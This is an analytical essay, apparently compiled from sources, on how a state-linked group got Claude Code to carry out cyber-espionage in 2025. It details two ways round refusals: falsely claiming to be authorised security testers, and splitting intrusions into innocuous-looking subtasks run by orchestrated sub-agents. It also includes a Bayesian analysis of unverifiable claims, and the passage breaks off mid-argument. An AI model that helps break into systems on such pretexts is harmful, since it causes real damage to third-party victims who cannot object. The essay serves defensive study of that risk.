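# How the 2025 Claude Code espionage campaign induced compliance through role-play and subtasking

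## The September 2025 operation and the sources that describe it

In September 2025 a group of hackers used Claude Code, a programming tool made by the American AI company Anthropic, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations around the world, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, spent the next ten days mapping it and closing accounts, and on 13 November described the case in a public report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, and called the case the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention. China's government rejected the accusation.

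Anthropic trains Claude, the model inside Claude Code, to refuse harmful work, so the operators had to get around that training. By the company's account, they posed as staff of legitimate security firms doing defensive tests, and they split each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked ordinary when Claude received them one at a time.

### Agents, tools and authorised attacks

Claude is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. On its own, it can only advise. Claude Code lets it act by writing and running programs, reading the output and using other software on the computer. A model that repeatedly takes an action, receives the result and chooses its next step is called an agent, and it can work for hours with little human direction.

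A user can run many copies of the model at once. Each running copy, or instance, has access only to its context, which is the text available to it when it chooses a step. Two instances working on the same break-in share no information unless a person or program passes text from one to the other. An instance that receives one piece of a larger job from another instance or a controlling program is called a sub-agent.

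The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting a model to outside tools and data. A developer writes a small server that presents a tool, such as a web browser or a database, in the standard form so that the model can operate it. GTG-1002 used MCP to connect Claude to its hacking tools. The group also wrote its own controlling software, the framework, which passed tasks to Claude, stored the results and moved the operation from phase to phase.

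A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner has authorised to find weaknesses before somebody else does. Testers and intruders run many of the same scanners and password crackers. The difference is that testers have permission, which is not visible in the commands they run.

### Where the account comes from

Nearly everything public about the operation comes from Anthropic. Only Anthropic could see how the group used Claude, and it acknowledged that it has visibility only into Claude's usage. On 13 November 2025 it released a full report and a shorter post for general readers, both under the same title. The post first put the peak of the attack at thousands of requests per second. A day later Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", which lowered the claimed speed by a factor of roughly a thousand. The full report already had the lower rate.

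The two documents also differ on attribution. In the full report, Anthropic stated without qualification that a Chinese state-sponsored group conducted the operation, but in the post it presented this as a high-confidence assessment.

Two Anthropic employees filled in some of what the documents left out. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, gave interviews to The Wall Street Journal (2025), which published its story the day the report came out, and to CyberScoop for *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Logan Graham, who heads the team that studies dangerous capabilities in Anthropic's models, testified under oath before two congressional subcommittees on 17 December. His written statement, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), gives more detail on attribution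 than any other public document. Anthropic briefly discussed the case again in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on later operations, which also explains that GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's internal label for actors it sees abusing AI.

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques that security teams use as a common vocabulary. Its entry on the operation, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, appears to put Anthropic's account into standard terms, so it does not count as independent confirmation. The entry lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, all citing the same reference, and its descriptions follow Anthropic's report almost step for step. A second reference appears only beside the opening summary. The entry goes further than Anthropic's report in one place. Anthropic wrote that the group ran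 commands on dedicated penetration-testing systems, but MITRE classifies these as servers that an attacker has compromised, which Anthropic never claimed.

### From target to handover

An intrusion began when a person entered a target. The framework then had Claude scout several targets in parallel, with a separate context for each. At this stage the operators had to get the model to cooperate, so they falsely presented the work as defensive testing.

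Claude catalogued each target's systems, examined how users signed in and looked for possible weaknesses, partly by operating a web browser through MCP. At one organisation the group broke into, Claude mapped the internal network and identified the databases and other high-value systems. Elsewhere it listed hundreds of services and endpoints without human guidance.

Once Claude had a weakness to work with, it researched the weakness, wrote code to exploit it, confirmed that the code worked and wrote up the findings. The operation then halted at an approval point to wait for a human decision. In an example from Anthropic's report, the sequence from first scan to a foothold inside the target took Claude one to four hours, while reading the findings and approving the exploitation took the operator two to ten minutes.

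Claude then collected credentials from the systems it had reached, tested them elsewhere in the network to work out which systems each one opened, and used them to move between systems. Operators reviewed the credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems. Anthropic judged the next phase, data collection, to be the most autonomous. Claude queried databases, extracted account details, created a hidden account so the group could return, and sorted the stolen material by its intelligence value. In the report's second example, Claude worked for two to six hours on one such extraction, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what would leave the victim's network.

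Claude kept structured notes throughout on the services it had found, the credentials it had gathered and the attack's progress. These notes allowed one operator to take over from another and a campaign to resume after an interruption. Anthropic saw evidence that GTG-1002 handed lasting access to further teams once the first intrusions had met their goals.

The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that penetration testers already use, and focused its own development on connecting them to Claude. Graham told Congress that the campaign applied known methods at scale and produced no fundamentally novel attack techniques.

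### The figures and what they measure

Anthropic counted roughly 30 targets and confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. According to a copy of The Verge's story on the Journal's interview, four victims lost sensitive data, which would be about one target in seven or eight. Some coverage blurred attempts with successes. CyberScoop's article, for example, opened by claiming that the group had breached at least 30 organisations. It is also unclear how many of the targets were American, and Anthropic has named none of them. At the December hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner spoke of an attack on US organisations, while Graham's written statement described the targets as systems of foreign governments and global companies.

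The most widely repeated figure is that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but the sources differ on what work that percentage covers. Anthropic applied it to "tactical" work in the full report and to the whole campaign in the shorter post. Graham applied it at one point to the campaign's tasks and at another to work that previously required people. Anthropic based the tactical version on the operation's tempo, request volume and activity patterns, but it has not published the calculation. Nothing in these documents indicates that the figure includes the work of building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the entire system.

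The two timed examples allow a rough check on Anthropic's estimate that humans contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the effort over the whole operation. At the extremes of the ranges given, the operator's share of the working time was between about 1 and 14 per cent, which is within or below that estimate. Both figures can be right, because the examples leave out setting up a campaign, and minutes at a keyboard are a poor measure of effort.

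Anthropic's post estimated that human intervention was needed at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign." CyberScoop's reporter found at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checked Claude's output or sent the model back to do more. According to The Verge, Klein said a person stepped in at a few points to tell Claude to continue or stop, or to question a result that looked wrong.

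Graham made a preliminary estimate that Claude, under one human operator, did the work of a ten-person team. Klein gave CyberScoop the same number. Neither said what tools the ten people would be using. Claude gave GTG-1002 a much smaller advantage if they meant a team equipped with the automated tools already on the market than if they meant a team typing commands by hand.

Anthropic treated the request rate as proof that the model was working autonomously and not merely answering an operator's questions. A person at a keyboard cannot send several requests a second, but an ordinary scanning program easily can, so the rate shows that the work was automated without showing how much of the automation needed a model. Anthropic's more directly relevant observation was a large gap between the data going into Claude and the text coming out, which the company took as a sign that Claude was analysing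 stolen information and not writing explanations for a human reader.

### The Chinese connection

Anthropic's report of 13 November named a state sponsor without explaining how the company had identified it. The New York Times pointed this out in a story that The Star carried in Malaysia as *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Klein's and Graham's accounts later gave the reasons, which rest on evidence about the attackers' machinery, targets and habits.

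Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored actors. Graham cited technical evidence from the network the operators used to disguise their access to Claude accounts. Both men said the choice of victims fitted known Chinese interests, and Klein said it matched the goals of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The logs showed a working day from nine to six and no activity at weekends. Graham added that the operators took lunch breaks that matched the Chinese workday and observed Chinese national holidays, while CyberScoop more cautiously reported a single holiday on which the group appeared inactive. Klein also said he could not disclose all the evidence pointing to China.

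The evidence for the attribution varies in strength. Activity that follows office hours and holidays suggests where the operators work, and perhaps that they have salaried jobs, but it cannot identify their employer, and a careful impostor could imitate it. A match between the victims and a government's interests is also only suggestive, particularly when the list of victims is secret. The overlap in infrastructure is the only evidence here that could be strong enough to support the attribution, but Anthropic has not made it public. Outsiders can reasonably find the attribution plausible, but they cannot test it.

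The wording of the attribution has varied accordingly. Graham told Congress that the Chinese Communist Party sponsored the group. MITRE used "likely China nexus". In its September 2026 report, Anthropic called the case a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", which is weaker wording than any it used in 2025.

China responded on 14 November, when a Bloomberg reporter raised the allegation at a briefing. In the transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), Lin said that he was not familiar with the specifics. He called the accusation groundless and without evidence, said that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law, and rejected "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". He did not address the infrastructure, the targets or the dates, but Anthropic had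 published no evidence on any of them for him to rebut.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at the networking company Cisco, raised a different doubt with CyberScoop. She said that Chinese state hackers have access to their own private models, and that a large American provider is far better placed to catch misuse than a developer that releases a model for others to run. She argued that a group trying to avoid detection would build something in-house, and inferred that these hackers wanted to be seen, perhaps to show the US government that they could do what it feared.

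Graham's testimony suggests an answer, although he was not replying to her. He argued that the group used an American model because American models were the best available, and he credited US restrictions on chip exports to China for that lead. He was urging Congress to keep the restrictions at the time, so the explanation suited his case. His account of the group's precautions is stronger evidence against Saade's theory. The operators hid their traffic behind a private network and spread the work over many accounts, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted publicity. Other cases also count against the theory. In August 2025, as the New York Times story recalls, Anthropic had reported Chinese hackers using its AI against telecommunications providers and government databases in Vietnam. By September 2026, Anthropic had also documented an espionage group using Claude throughout its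 operations, and it judged the group's conduct consistent with Russian state work. State-linked hackers seem willing to risk detection to use a capable model.

### How far "autonomous" fits

Anthropic's main claim was that an AI had carried out most of a cyberattack. At the December hearing, Representative Josh Brecheen, who chairs one of the two subcommittees, went further, saying the case showed that complex attacks could now run with "little to no human interaction". But Graham wrote in a statement that the attack still fundamentally required a human operator at various decision points, and that operators had to spend time checking results because Claude sometimes made them up.

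Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". People had to design the framework, set up the servers behind it and connect the tools, and a person still had to review Claude's list of a target's assets before penetration testing began. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, expressed a similar view in the New York Times story, saying that the balance was shifting towards automation but that human orchestration "still anchors key elements".

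The debate over whether to call the operation "autonomous" involves less disagreement than its tone suggests. Nobody disputes that people designed the system, chose the victims and approved the escalations, or that Claude did most of the steps in between. People who object to the word are considering the design work, and people who accept it are considering the execution. Execution matters more for scale, because a group that has built its framework once can reuse it against one target after another, which let a single operator supervise so much activity. Design matters more for who could repeat the attack, because it shows how much skill a group needed before Claude was useful to it.

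The need for humans to build the scaffolding limited the 2025 operation, but it gives less reassurance about future ones. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that the GTG-1002 campaign's operating model had spread to every class of actor it had since investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that anyone can now download public frameworks that reproduce much of the same scaffolding.

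### What outsiders can check

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses or fingerprints of malicious files, which defenders use to check their own systems for the same intruder. He said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing products already detect them, so the report gave defenders nothing to act on. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others that have information-sharing agreements with the company, but did not want to make them public. Graham later confirmed that the recipients included other leading AI developers.

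The reply answers only half of the complaint, because private sharing helps the organisations that receive the information but leaves everyone else unable to confirm that the intrusions happened as described. Anthropic's own description of a toolkit made mostly of open-source programs supports Beaumont's point about the techniques. Anthropic's practice has since changed somewhat. Its September 2026 report names the malware in its account of the Russian-linked group and includes a section for indicators of compromise.

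Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but wrote that the public still could not tell which tasks AI had truly accelerated and which standard tools could have done as well. She added that the public also did not know how the chains of agents operated, where the model had invented things, how often humans had stepped in or how reliable the output had been. She wanted to see prompts, code samples, failures and friction points.

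Anthropic has answered parts of this list. The timed examples and the count of decision points give some idea of how often humans intervened, and Graham described the kinds of false result that Claude produced, but not how often each occurred. Neither the company nor its witnesses have released any of the operators' prompts. There are good reasons to withhold text that got a model to help with a break-in, but its absence mainly makes it harder to determine why Claude complied. The public evidence of what the operators told Claude is a few sentences of paraphrase, all written by Anthropic, that do not quite agree with one another.

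## The false claim to be defensive security testers

In every account Anthropic has given, the operators passed their intrusions off as defensive security work. The accounts differ on who was supposed to be the security professional. In the full report, the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms, while in the shorter post they told Claude that it worked for one. A month later, Graham made a narrower claim in his written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, writing that the attackers deceived the model "in some instances" by falsely stating that they were conducting ethical, defensive tests.

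### How the versions differ

Graham's spoken evidence differed again. In his opening remarks he said that the attackers deceived the model into believing that "the tasks were ethical cybersecurity tests", which does not specify who was supposedly doing the testing. When Representative Magaziner questioned him, Graham began to say that they had led the model to believe it was doing something ethical. Magaziner interrupted with his own summary, which was that the attackers asked for help protecting themselves from a cyberattack and the answers exposed the weaknesses they wanted to find. Graham agreed that this was "one of the components".

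In Magaziner's version, the operators told a different lie by posing as the owners of their targets. A company examining its own systems needs nobody else's permission, while a firm examining a client's systems needs the client's. Graham was replying to a layman's summary in a five-minute round of questions, so his agreement is weak evidence that the operators ever told this lie.

The phrase "in some instances" most naturally means "in some cases", which implies that in other cases the operators got Claude's help without this lie. They may have done so by making their requests look ordinary. Anthropic wrote in the full report that the operators presented tasks as "routine technical requests", using crafted prompts and "established personas", and a request that looks routine may need no story about a security firm. Yet in the same report Anthropic called role-play "the key" to getting Claude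 to take part, which fits poorly with a lie that the operators told only some of the time. MITRE also mentions personas in its entry but does not specify whether they belonged to the operators or to Claude.

### A lie about the user and a role for the model

A lie about the user is a false factual claim about someone outside the conversation. A model can weigh it against the other evidence in the context and doubt it.

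Developers often give models roles honestly, as instructions about how to behave. A shop that has Claude answer customers under another name, as a member of its staff, is not trying to fool Claude. The claim that Claude works for a security firm is literally false but harmless in itself. The danger is in what the role implies, which is that the firm exists, that its clients agreed to the tests, and that the person giving orders has the authority to give them.

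Claiming to be a tester also leaves the model an outsider deciding whether to believe a stranger, whereas giving it a role at the firm puts it in the position of an employee, who would normally expect a manager to have settled the contract before handing out the work. Anthropic has not published enough to tell whether this difference affected Claude's behaviour.

The word "role-play" adds to the confusion because, between a person and a chatbot, it usually means a story that both treat as fiction. In its full report, Anthropic used the word for the operators' own impersonation, which it compared to social engineering, or tricking people into giving an intruder access. It wrote that the operators "convinced" Claude that the testing was real, so by its account Claude was deceived and had not knowingly joined in a fiction.

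A company trying to prevent a repeat of the campaign can counter lies about users by checking who its users are. To counter false roles, it needs to train the model not to treat a job title in its instructions as proof that anyone authorised the work.

Both versions may be true. A person can claim to work for a firm and tell Claude that it works there too, and a short post for general readers may have condensed the story. Anthropic wrote in the full report that the operators had groups of Claude instances work as "autonomous penetration testing orchestrators and agents", which gives some support for the role. That phrase could be a job description the operators wrote, or only Anthropic's description of what the instances did.

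Anthropic has also not disclosed which instances received the false story. The operators may have told it to every instance or only to those that coordinated the others. A sub-agent would have received it only if a person, another instance or the framework passed it on. It is also not public whether the operators named a firm and, if so, whether the firm was real. Anthropic referred to "firms" in the full report and to one firm in the post, but this difference doesn't resolve either question.

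The published accounts omit two further details that affect how much blame the model deserves. The first is whether the operators claimed that the targets had consented. Working for a security firm does not make a test lawful, so a model that accepted the job title alone had much weaker grounds for helping than one that was also told of a signed contract. The second is whether the operators opened with the pretext or produced it after Claude had refused. An explanation that appears only after a refusal deserves more suspicion, because the person then has an obvious motive to invent one.

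### What a model can check

Honest testers use the same kinds of tools as intruders and take the same kinds of actions. A tester hired to find out how far an intruder could get will scan the network, write code to exploit a weakness, collect passwords and use them to reach other machines. The written findings that Claude produced for its operators also resemble what a testing firm delivers at the end of a contract.

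Permission from a third party separates legitimate security testers from attackers. MIT's teaching slides on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against unauthorised access to computers, advise researchers to get permission for every resource they use and to make sure it comes from the right people. An honest tester can get this wrong, for instance by relying on a manager who had no power to approve the test.

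Professional testers have a contract that proves their permission, and usually a scope document that lists the systems they may touch. If a model receives such a document, it comes from the person whose honesty is in question, and the model cannot call the client or find a public page that confirms a private contract. Public bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outsiders for reporting flaws, are a partial exception. They usually publish the systems that are open to testing, so an agent with a web browser could look them up.

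People can check a claim to be a security tester more thoroughly outside the conversation. Applicants to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted professionals fewer restrictions, must provide evidence such as identity documents, a business registration or a testing accreditation. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

Bug bounty programmes faced the problem of impostors long before language models did. Senator Jerry Moran asked Mårten Mickos, then chief executive of the bug bounty company HackerOne, what would stop a criminal from posing as a researcher. In *Response to Written Questions Submitted by Honorable Jerry Moran to Mårten Mickos*, Mickos answered that intent separates the two. He added that the programmes give participants no particular benefit or special access, and create extra work for them. An impostor therefore gains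 little by joining, so organisers can tolerate some uncertainty about who is taking part. Claude lacks this protection, because someone who persuades it that they are a security tester gets hours of skilled labour.

### The rules for users and the guidance for Claude

Anthropic has published separate rules for Claude's users and for the model itself, and the rules for users changed during the campaign. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), posted on 15 August, announced a new section against malicious attacks on computers and networks, effective from 15 September. The section is headed "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems", according to Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*. Anthropic also said in the update that it continued to support work that strengthens security, such as finding vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent.

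Anthropic issued separate guidance on agents at the same time, in an article titled *Using agents according to our usage policy*. A December 2025 copy of the article bars users from having agents install backdoors without authorisation or run commands that attempt to exploit a system. The heading above these items limits them to "unauthorized" access.

A later edition of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* explicitly allows lawful security research and testing when the user owns or operates the system, has the owner's authorisation, or is working within an authorised bug bounty programme. It bans the same activities when the owner has not agreed.

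An honest penetration tester was therefore within the rules in September 2025, while GTG-1002 was plainly outside them. The rules are sensible, but they depend on whether the user is telling the truth about being a tester, which Claude cannot observe. They help Anthropic justify closing an account once it has discovered an intrusion, but do little to help Claude recognise one from the request alone.

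Claude's constitution is the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to think and behave. Anthropic published a new version in January 2026, about four months after the campaign, so that version cannot explain what Claude did in September. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude typically cannot verify who it is talking to, and suggests that Claude imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message and ask which response would be the best policy for all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one requester in a thousand, or in a million, could use the help to harm others. Other tasks are acceptable even if most requesters have bad intentions, because they could do little damage with the answer.

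Under the same guidance, a person's stated reasons can make Claude more or less willing to help. In Anthropic's example, a person asks about the maximum doses of a medicine. Claude may give more latitude when it has good evidence that the person is a doctor, while remembering that people also pose as doctors to get around its safeguards. Anthropic also lists assuming bad intent on thin evidence among the faults of an overcautious model.

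The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on cyber operations that are clearly intended for a harmful offensive purpose and could cause substantial damage. If the model believes an attacker's false claim of defensive testing, the harmful purpose is no longer clear to it, so it weighs probabilities and harms instead of applying the prohibition.

### What a free claim is worth

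Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people ask Claude for the same piece of intrusive security work, and that 1,000 are attackers and 999,000 are honest testers. If 90 per cent of each group say they are doing authorised defensive testing, the claim comes from 900 attackers and 899,100 honest testers. The chance that someone making the claim is an attacker is then 900 in 900,000, or 0.1 per cent. This is the same as the chance for the whole million, so the claim carries no information.

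A model can underestimate the danger by assuming that attackers rarely make the claim. If it assumes that only 9 per cent of them do, it expects 90 attackers among 899,190 claimants and puts the chance that a claimant is an attacker at about 0.01 per cent. The true figure is 0.1 per cent, ten times higher.

The same mistake distorts its estimate for people who do not mention their work. It assumes that the other 910 attackers are among 100,810 silent requesters, which gives each a chance of about 0.9 per cent of being an attacker, when the true figure is again 0.1 per cent. It would trust the liars too much and be too suspicious of honest testers who did not mention their work.

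Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why the 90 per cent figures do not matter in themselves:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × (share of attackers who make it ÷ share of honest testers who make it)

The odds before the claim are 1 to 999. If both shares are equal, the fraction is one and the odds do not change, however common the claim is.

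| Attackers who make the claim | Honest testers who make it | Chance that a claimant is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 9% | 90% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 30% | 0.3% |

Magaziner told Graham that a request for help finding one's own vulnerabilities should raise an instant flag, since the person might have a nefarious purpose. That suspicion is reasonable if honest people seldom explain themselves and attackers usually do, which is the case in the last row. But even there, 333 honest testers make the claim for every attacker who does, so a system that blocked everyone it flagged would almost always block the wrong person.

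The proportions would also change, because an attacker can make the claim without effort or expense. Suppose only 9 per cent of attackers made it at first, so that a model was right to find it reassuring. Other attackers would learn that it worked and start making it too, until it no longer helped to distinguish them from real testers. Economists call a statement of this kind cheap talk. An accreditation or a verified company registration remains more useful as evidence, because an impostor would need time and money to get one and would run a greater risk of being caught.

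The size of the error matters because the model has to weigh the chance and harm of misuse against the benefit of helping. If one in 1,000 people asking is an attacker, helping everybody does more good than harm on average as long as the damage one attacker does is less than 999 times the benefit to one honest tester. A model that estimates the share of attackers at 0.01 per cent would accept damage almost 10,000 times the benefit, so it would agree to far more dangerous tasks based on a claim that anyone could type.

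### What discounting the claim costs

This reasoning supports giving an unverified claim very little weight, at least when the possible harm is large. It does not imply that Claude should refuse everyone who makes the claim. A model that ignores the claim in the example returns to an estimate of 0.1 per cent, which is low enough to help with many tasks. The claim affects the outcome only for tasks that are too dangerous at 0.1 per cent but acceptable at 0.01 per cent.

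For those tasks, disregarding the claim and refusing every claimant in the example would stop 900 attackers but turn away 899,100 honest testers. Royal Hansen, who leads privacy, safety and security engineering at Google, testified alongside Graham that defenders far outnumber attackers and need the kind of automation GTG-1002 used. Graham argued that future security depends largely on making models useful to defenders and getting the models to them. In its report on the campaign, Anthropic defended releasing models with these abilities for the same reason.

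Requiring users to prove they are legitimate testers would burden some defenders more than others. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor on the same panel, pointed out that hospitals, schools and small businesses often lack specialised security staff and rely on slow or manual processes. A large bank can show Anthropic its certificates and name its testing team, but a school's only technician, trying to find out whether an old server is exposed, may only be able to offer an explanation.

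Coates's evidence also limits the argument, because he said that organisations often know about a vulnerability but are slow to install the fix. Citing a 2025 Verizon report, he reported that they take a median of 32 days to repair flaws in devices at the edge of a network, while attackers can begin mass exploitation of a known flaw in a median of five. Claude could shorten that delay by helping to install patches, review an organisation's own code or sort alerts. It can do this without deciding whether users are telling the truth about who they are, because an impostor gains little from such help. Anthropic likewise does not require users to join its verification programme for everyday work of this kind.

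The loss therefore falls mainly on people who need to attack a system to test it. Anthropic concedes that Claude may still block permitted work even for professionals it has approved. But wrongly helping an attacker harms the system's owner, who is not part of the conversation and cannot object, whereas a wrongly refused tester can seek verification, use another tool or do the work by hand. When a request involves breaking into somebody else's live system, that difference favours giving an unsupported claim to be a tester almost no weight, even though most people who make it may be telling the truth.

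## How the intrusions were split into separate tasks

If an unsupported claim to be a tester deserves almost no weight, a model has to judge a request mainly by the work itself, but the operators limited how much of that work each instance of Claude saw. In its full report, Anthropic described complex attacks broken into discrete technical tasks, each of which appeared legitimate "when evaluated in isolation". Anthropic and Graham between them described three levels of division. The framework took each intrusion through a series of phases, sub-agents received separate technical tasks, and many accounts ran separate instances against different targets.

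### Phases, tasks and accounts

Anthropic's full report divides the campaign into six phases, from choosing a target to handing over access, but it also lists four that the framework moved through by itself: reconnaissance, initial access, persistence (keeping a way back in) and the removal of data. Graham described three steps to Congress. The counts probably differ because the accounts vary in detail, and none of them need match the divisions in the group's software. The approval points are better evidence of where the software stopped.

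People who test and defend networks routinely describe intrusions in phases, so dividing an attack this way is not in itself a disguise. But it meant that a Claude instance assigned to reconnaissance could finish its task before the attackers had broken into any system.

The sub-agents' tasks varied greatly in size. Anthropic's examples are scanning for vulnerabilities, checking whether credentials work, extracting data and moving between systems. Checking one credential may take a single command, whereas moving between systems makes up about half of one phase in Anthropic's breakdown of the attack. Anthropic's timed example of a break-in lists five tasks, one of which was to deliver the exploit and establish a foothold in the target.

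An instance that carries out a task of that size breaks into a computer system, whoever owns it. The task can still look legitimate in isolation, but only because it resembles testing, not because it is small. A small task may need no explanation, while a large one is acceptable only if somebody has permission. Graham was more guarded than the full report on this point, writing in his statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security that separating the work "frequently" makes the parts seem benign.

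In the same statement, Graham described a network of many accounts using separate instances of the model to carry out parts of the attacks on different targets. Splitting the work between instances limits the information each one has. A single account can run many instances, but using several accounts makes the activity harder for Anthropic to connect, because the company can identify and close individual accounts.

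Graham's sentence doesn't specify whether each account had its own target or several accounts split one attack. The full report fits separate targets slightly better, since Anthropic wrote that Claude kept a separate operational context for each active campaign. With separate targets, an instance could learn a lot about one victim and nothing about the other 29 or so. Anthropic has not published how many accounts or instances were used, or how many tasks a typical instance received.

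### Where the overall picture was kept

The operators knew the whole plan, since they had chosen the targets and reviewed the results. According to Anthropic, the overall picture was otherwise held mainly in the framework. Its orchestration logic, which determined the next step, recorded the state of each attack, combined results from many sessions, and adapted later requests to what Claude had already found. A request could therefore depend on the whole history of an intrusion without containing it.

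Anthropic also wrote in the full report that Claude "maintained persistent operational context across sessions spanning multiple days". Claude instances have no memory of their own, so this must refer to stored records, most obviously Claude's structured notes on the campaign. According to MITRE ATT&CK, this state was stored on the servers that ran the group's penetration-testing tools. The two descriptions are compatible, because Claude could have written files that the framework then kept on those servers.

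It is less clear who read the notes. Anthropic wrote in its post that the notes would help the framework plan the next stage of the operation. If the framework used them only to fill in the details of the next narrow request, no instance needed to see more than its own part. But if the framework gave them to a fresh instance to continue the work, that instance received the history of the intrusion. Anthropic also wrote that campaigns resumed without operators having to reconstruct progress by hand, which fits either possibility.

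Anthropic was more explicit about a later case in its September 2026 report. A group it calls GTG-10007 targeted roughly fifty organisations. Its operators speak Chinese and probably live in Changsha. Between sessions, the group saved target lists, stolen credentials, the state of each operation and standing instructions, and a session could resume mid-campaign with all the accumulated context. If GTG-1002 worked the same way, splitting the work hid the campaign from the sub-agents but not from an instance that resumed it.

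### Who divided the work

Anthropic published two accounts of the splitting on the same day. In the post, Anthropic wrote that the attackers broke their attacks into small, seemingly innocent tasks, which Claude carried out without the full context of their malicious purpose. In the full report, Anthropic wrote that the framework used Claude as an orchestration system that divided complex attacks into tasks for Claude sub-agents. Graham and MITRE also say the attackers did the splitting, but Graham works for Anthropic and MITRE drew on Anthropic's account, so their agreement with the post adds little evidence.

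The full report is also inconsistent about what divided the work. Anthropic called Claude an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system and wrote that the framework's orchestration engine assigned Claude its work. In that description, the attackers' software divides the job and Claude carries out the pieces. But in the opening summary, Anthropic describes instances of Claude working in groups as orchestrators and agents, which implies that some instances directed others.

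The post may credit the attackers with what their software did. Klein's account to CyberScoop supports this reading. He said that an operator would enter a target, click a button and use a framework that people had built beforehand, so nobody was dividing up each attack by hand. Most plausibly, people fixed the order of the phases in the software, and Claude divided the work within a phase once it had seen what the target's network contained. A programmer can decide in advance that scanning comes before exploitation, but cannot list the jobs at an organisation whose systems nobody has examined yet. This is an inference, and as Easterly complained, the public does not know how the chains of agents operated.

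Later groups have used Claude to divide work. In the GTG-10007 case, Anthropic found that a lead agent broke down reconnaissance and the work that follows a break-in, then sent the pieces to many sub-agents running in parallel. Anthropic described this as a way of organising the operation and did not present it as a trick to win Claude's cooperation. Splitting work helps because a context can hold only so much text and several sub-agents working at once finish sooner, so GTG-1002 might have divided much of its work even if Claude had never refused anything.

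An instance of Claude can divide a job only if it has been given that job. To plan a whole intrusion, it would need to know the target, the aim and what earlier steps had achieved. Anthropic wrote that Claude carried out parts of the attacks without access to the broader malicious context. That could be true of every sub-agent but not of the instance that directed them. If a directing instance handled only one phase, it might not have seen the entire campaign, but it would have seen more than a single subtask.

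Splitting up the work would then explain why the sub-agents complied but not why the directing instance did. The pretext is the most likely reason the directing instance complied, because the plan for a real test and the plan for an intrusion could look much the same to an instance that believed the owner had agreed.

If Claude divided the work, it probably also wrote some of the sub-agents' instructions. Anthropic attributed the routine appearance of the tasks to the operators' crafted prompts, but delegation alone can also make tasks look routine. An instance assigning work to a sub-agent may name only the technical step, such as checking whether a password works, without explaining its purpose. Anthropic has published nothing to suggest that any instance deliberately hid the purpose from another.

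The answer also affects what better training could achieve. If the attackers or their software divided all the work, each instance saw only pieces, and even a very careful model might have had no good reason to refuse most of them. If a directing instance existed, its refusal would have stopped tasks from reaching every sub-agent below it. Training a model to examine a whole plan before delegating it would then be useful, although the operators could respond by moving the planning into ordinary software.

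### The order of the two methods

Graham described the deception and the splitting of tasks in opposite orders. In his written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, he said the attackers misled the model in some cases and then, "having convinced the models to comply", created the network of accounts whose instances worked on separate parts. In the hearing, Magaziner asked him why detection had taken about two weeks. Graham first described the private network that hid where the operation was coming from, then the splitting. He turned to the deception last, saying "then ultimately", before breaking off mid-sentence.

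Anthropic's post and CyberScoop's article also mention the splitting before the pretext. Anthropic's full report covers the two in different places, describing the splitting as part of the framework's design and the pretext as something the operators needed at the start of the campaign to persuade Claude to take part.

None of these orderings is good evidence of when each step happened. Graham's spoken answer was a list of obstacles to detection, and "ultimately" can mean "fundamentally" as well as "finally". His written version reads more like a sequence, but it cannot mean that persuading Claude once was enough for every instance, because each new instance had to be told the story again unless its task looked ordinary enough not to need it.

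The written order could describe how the campaign grew. The group may have tried its story on a small scale, found that it worked and then expanded to many accounts. The spoken order could describe how the operators handled individual intrusions. They would have split the work so that most tasks looked unremarkable, and used the pretext for those that still looked like an attack. Graham's statement that the deception happened only in some instances fits the second reading well. Anthropic's emphasis on role-play could fit it too, if the few instances that were given the story directed the rest.

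The two methods supported each other, whichever came first. The pretext could make a large task acceptable when splitting alone would not have disguised it. Splitting made the pretext harder to detect, because an instance that saw little of the operation had few chances to encounter work that did not belong in a test.

### Evidence spread across instances

Take the invented starting odds from the pretext example above, 1 to 999, or a 0.1 per cent chance that a requester is an attacker. Suppose an attacker is twice as likely as an honest tester to request each task an instance receives. Each request is then weak evidence of an attack, and honest people often make such requests.

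Bayes' rule applies once for each task:

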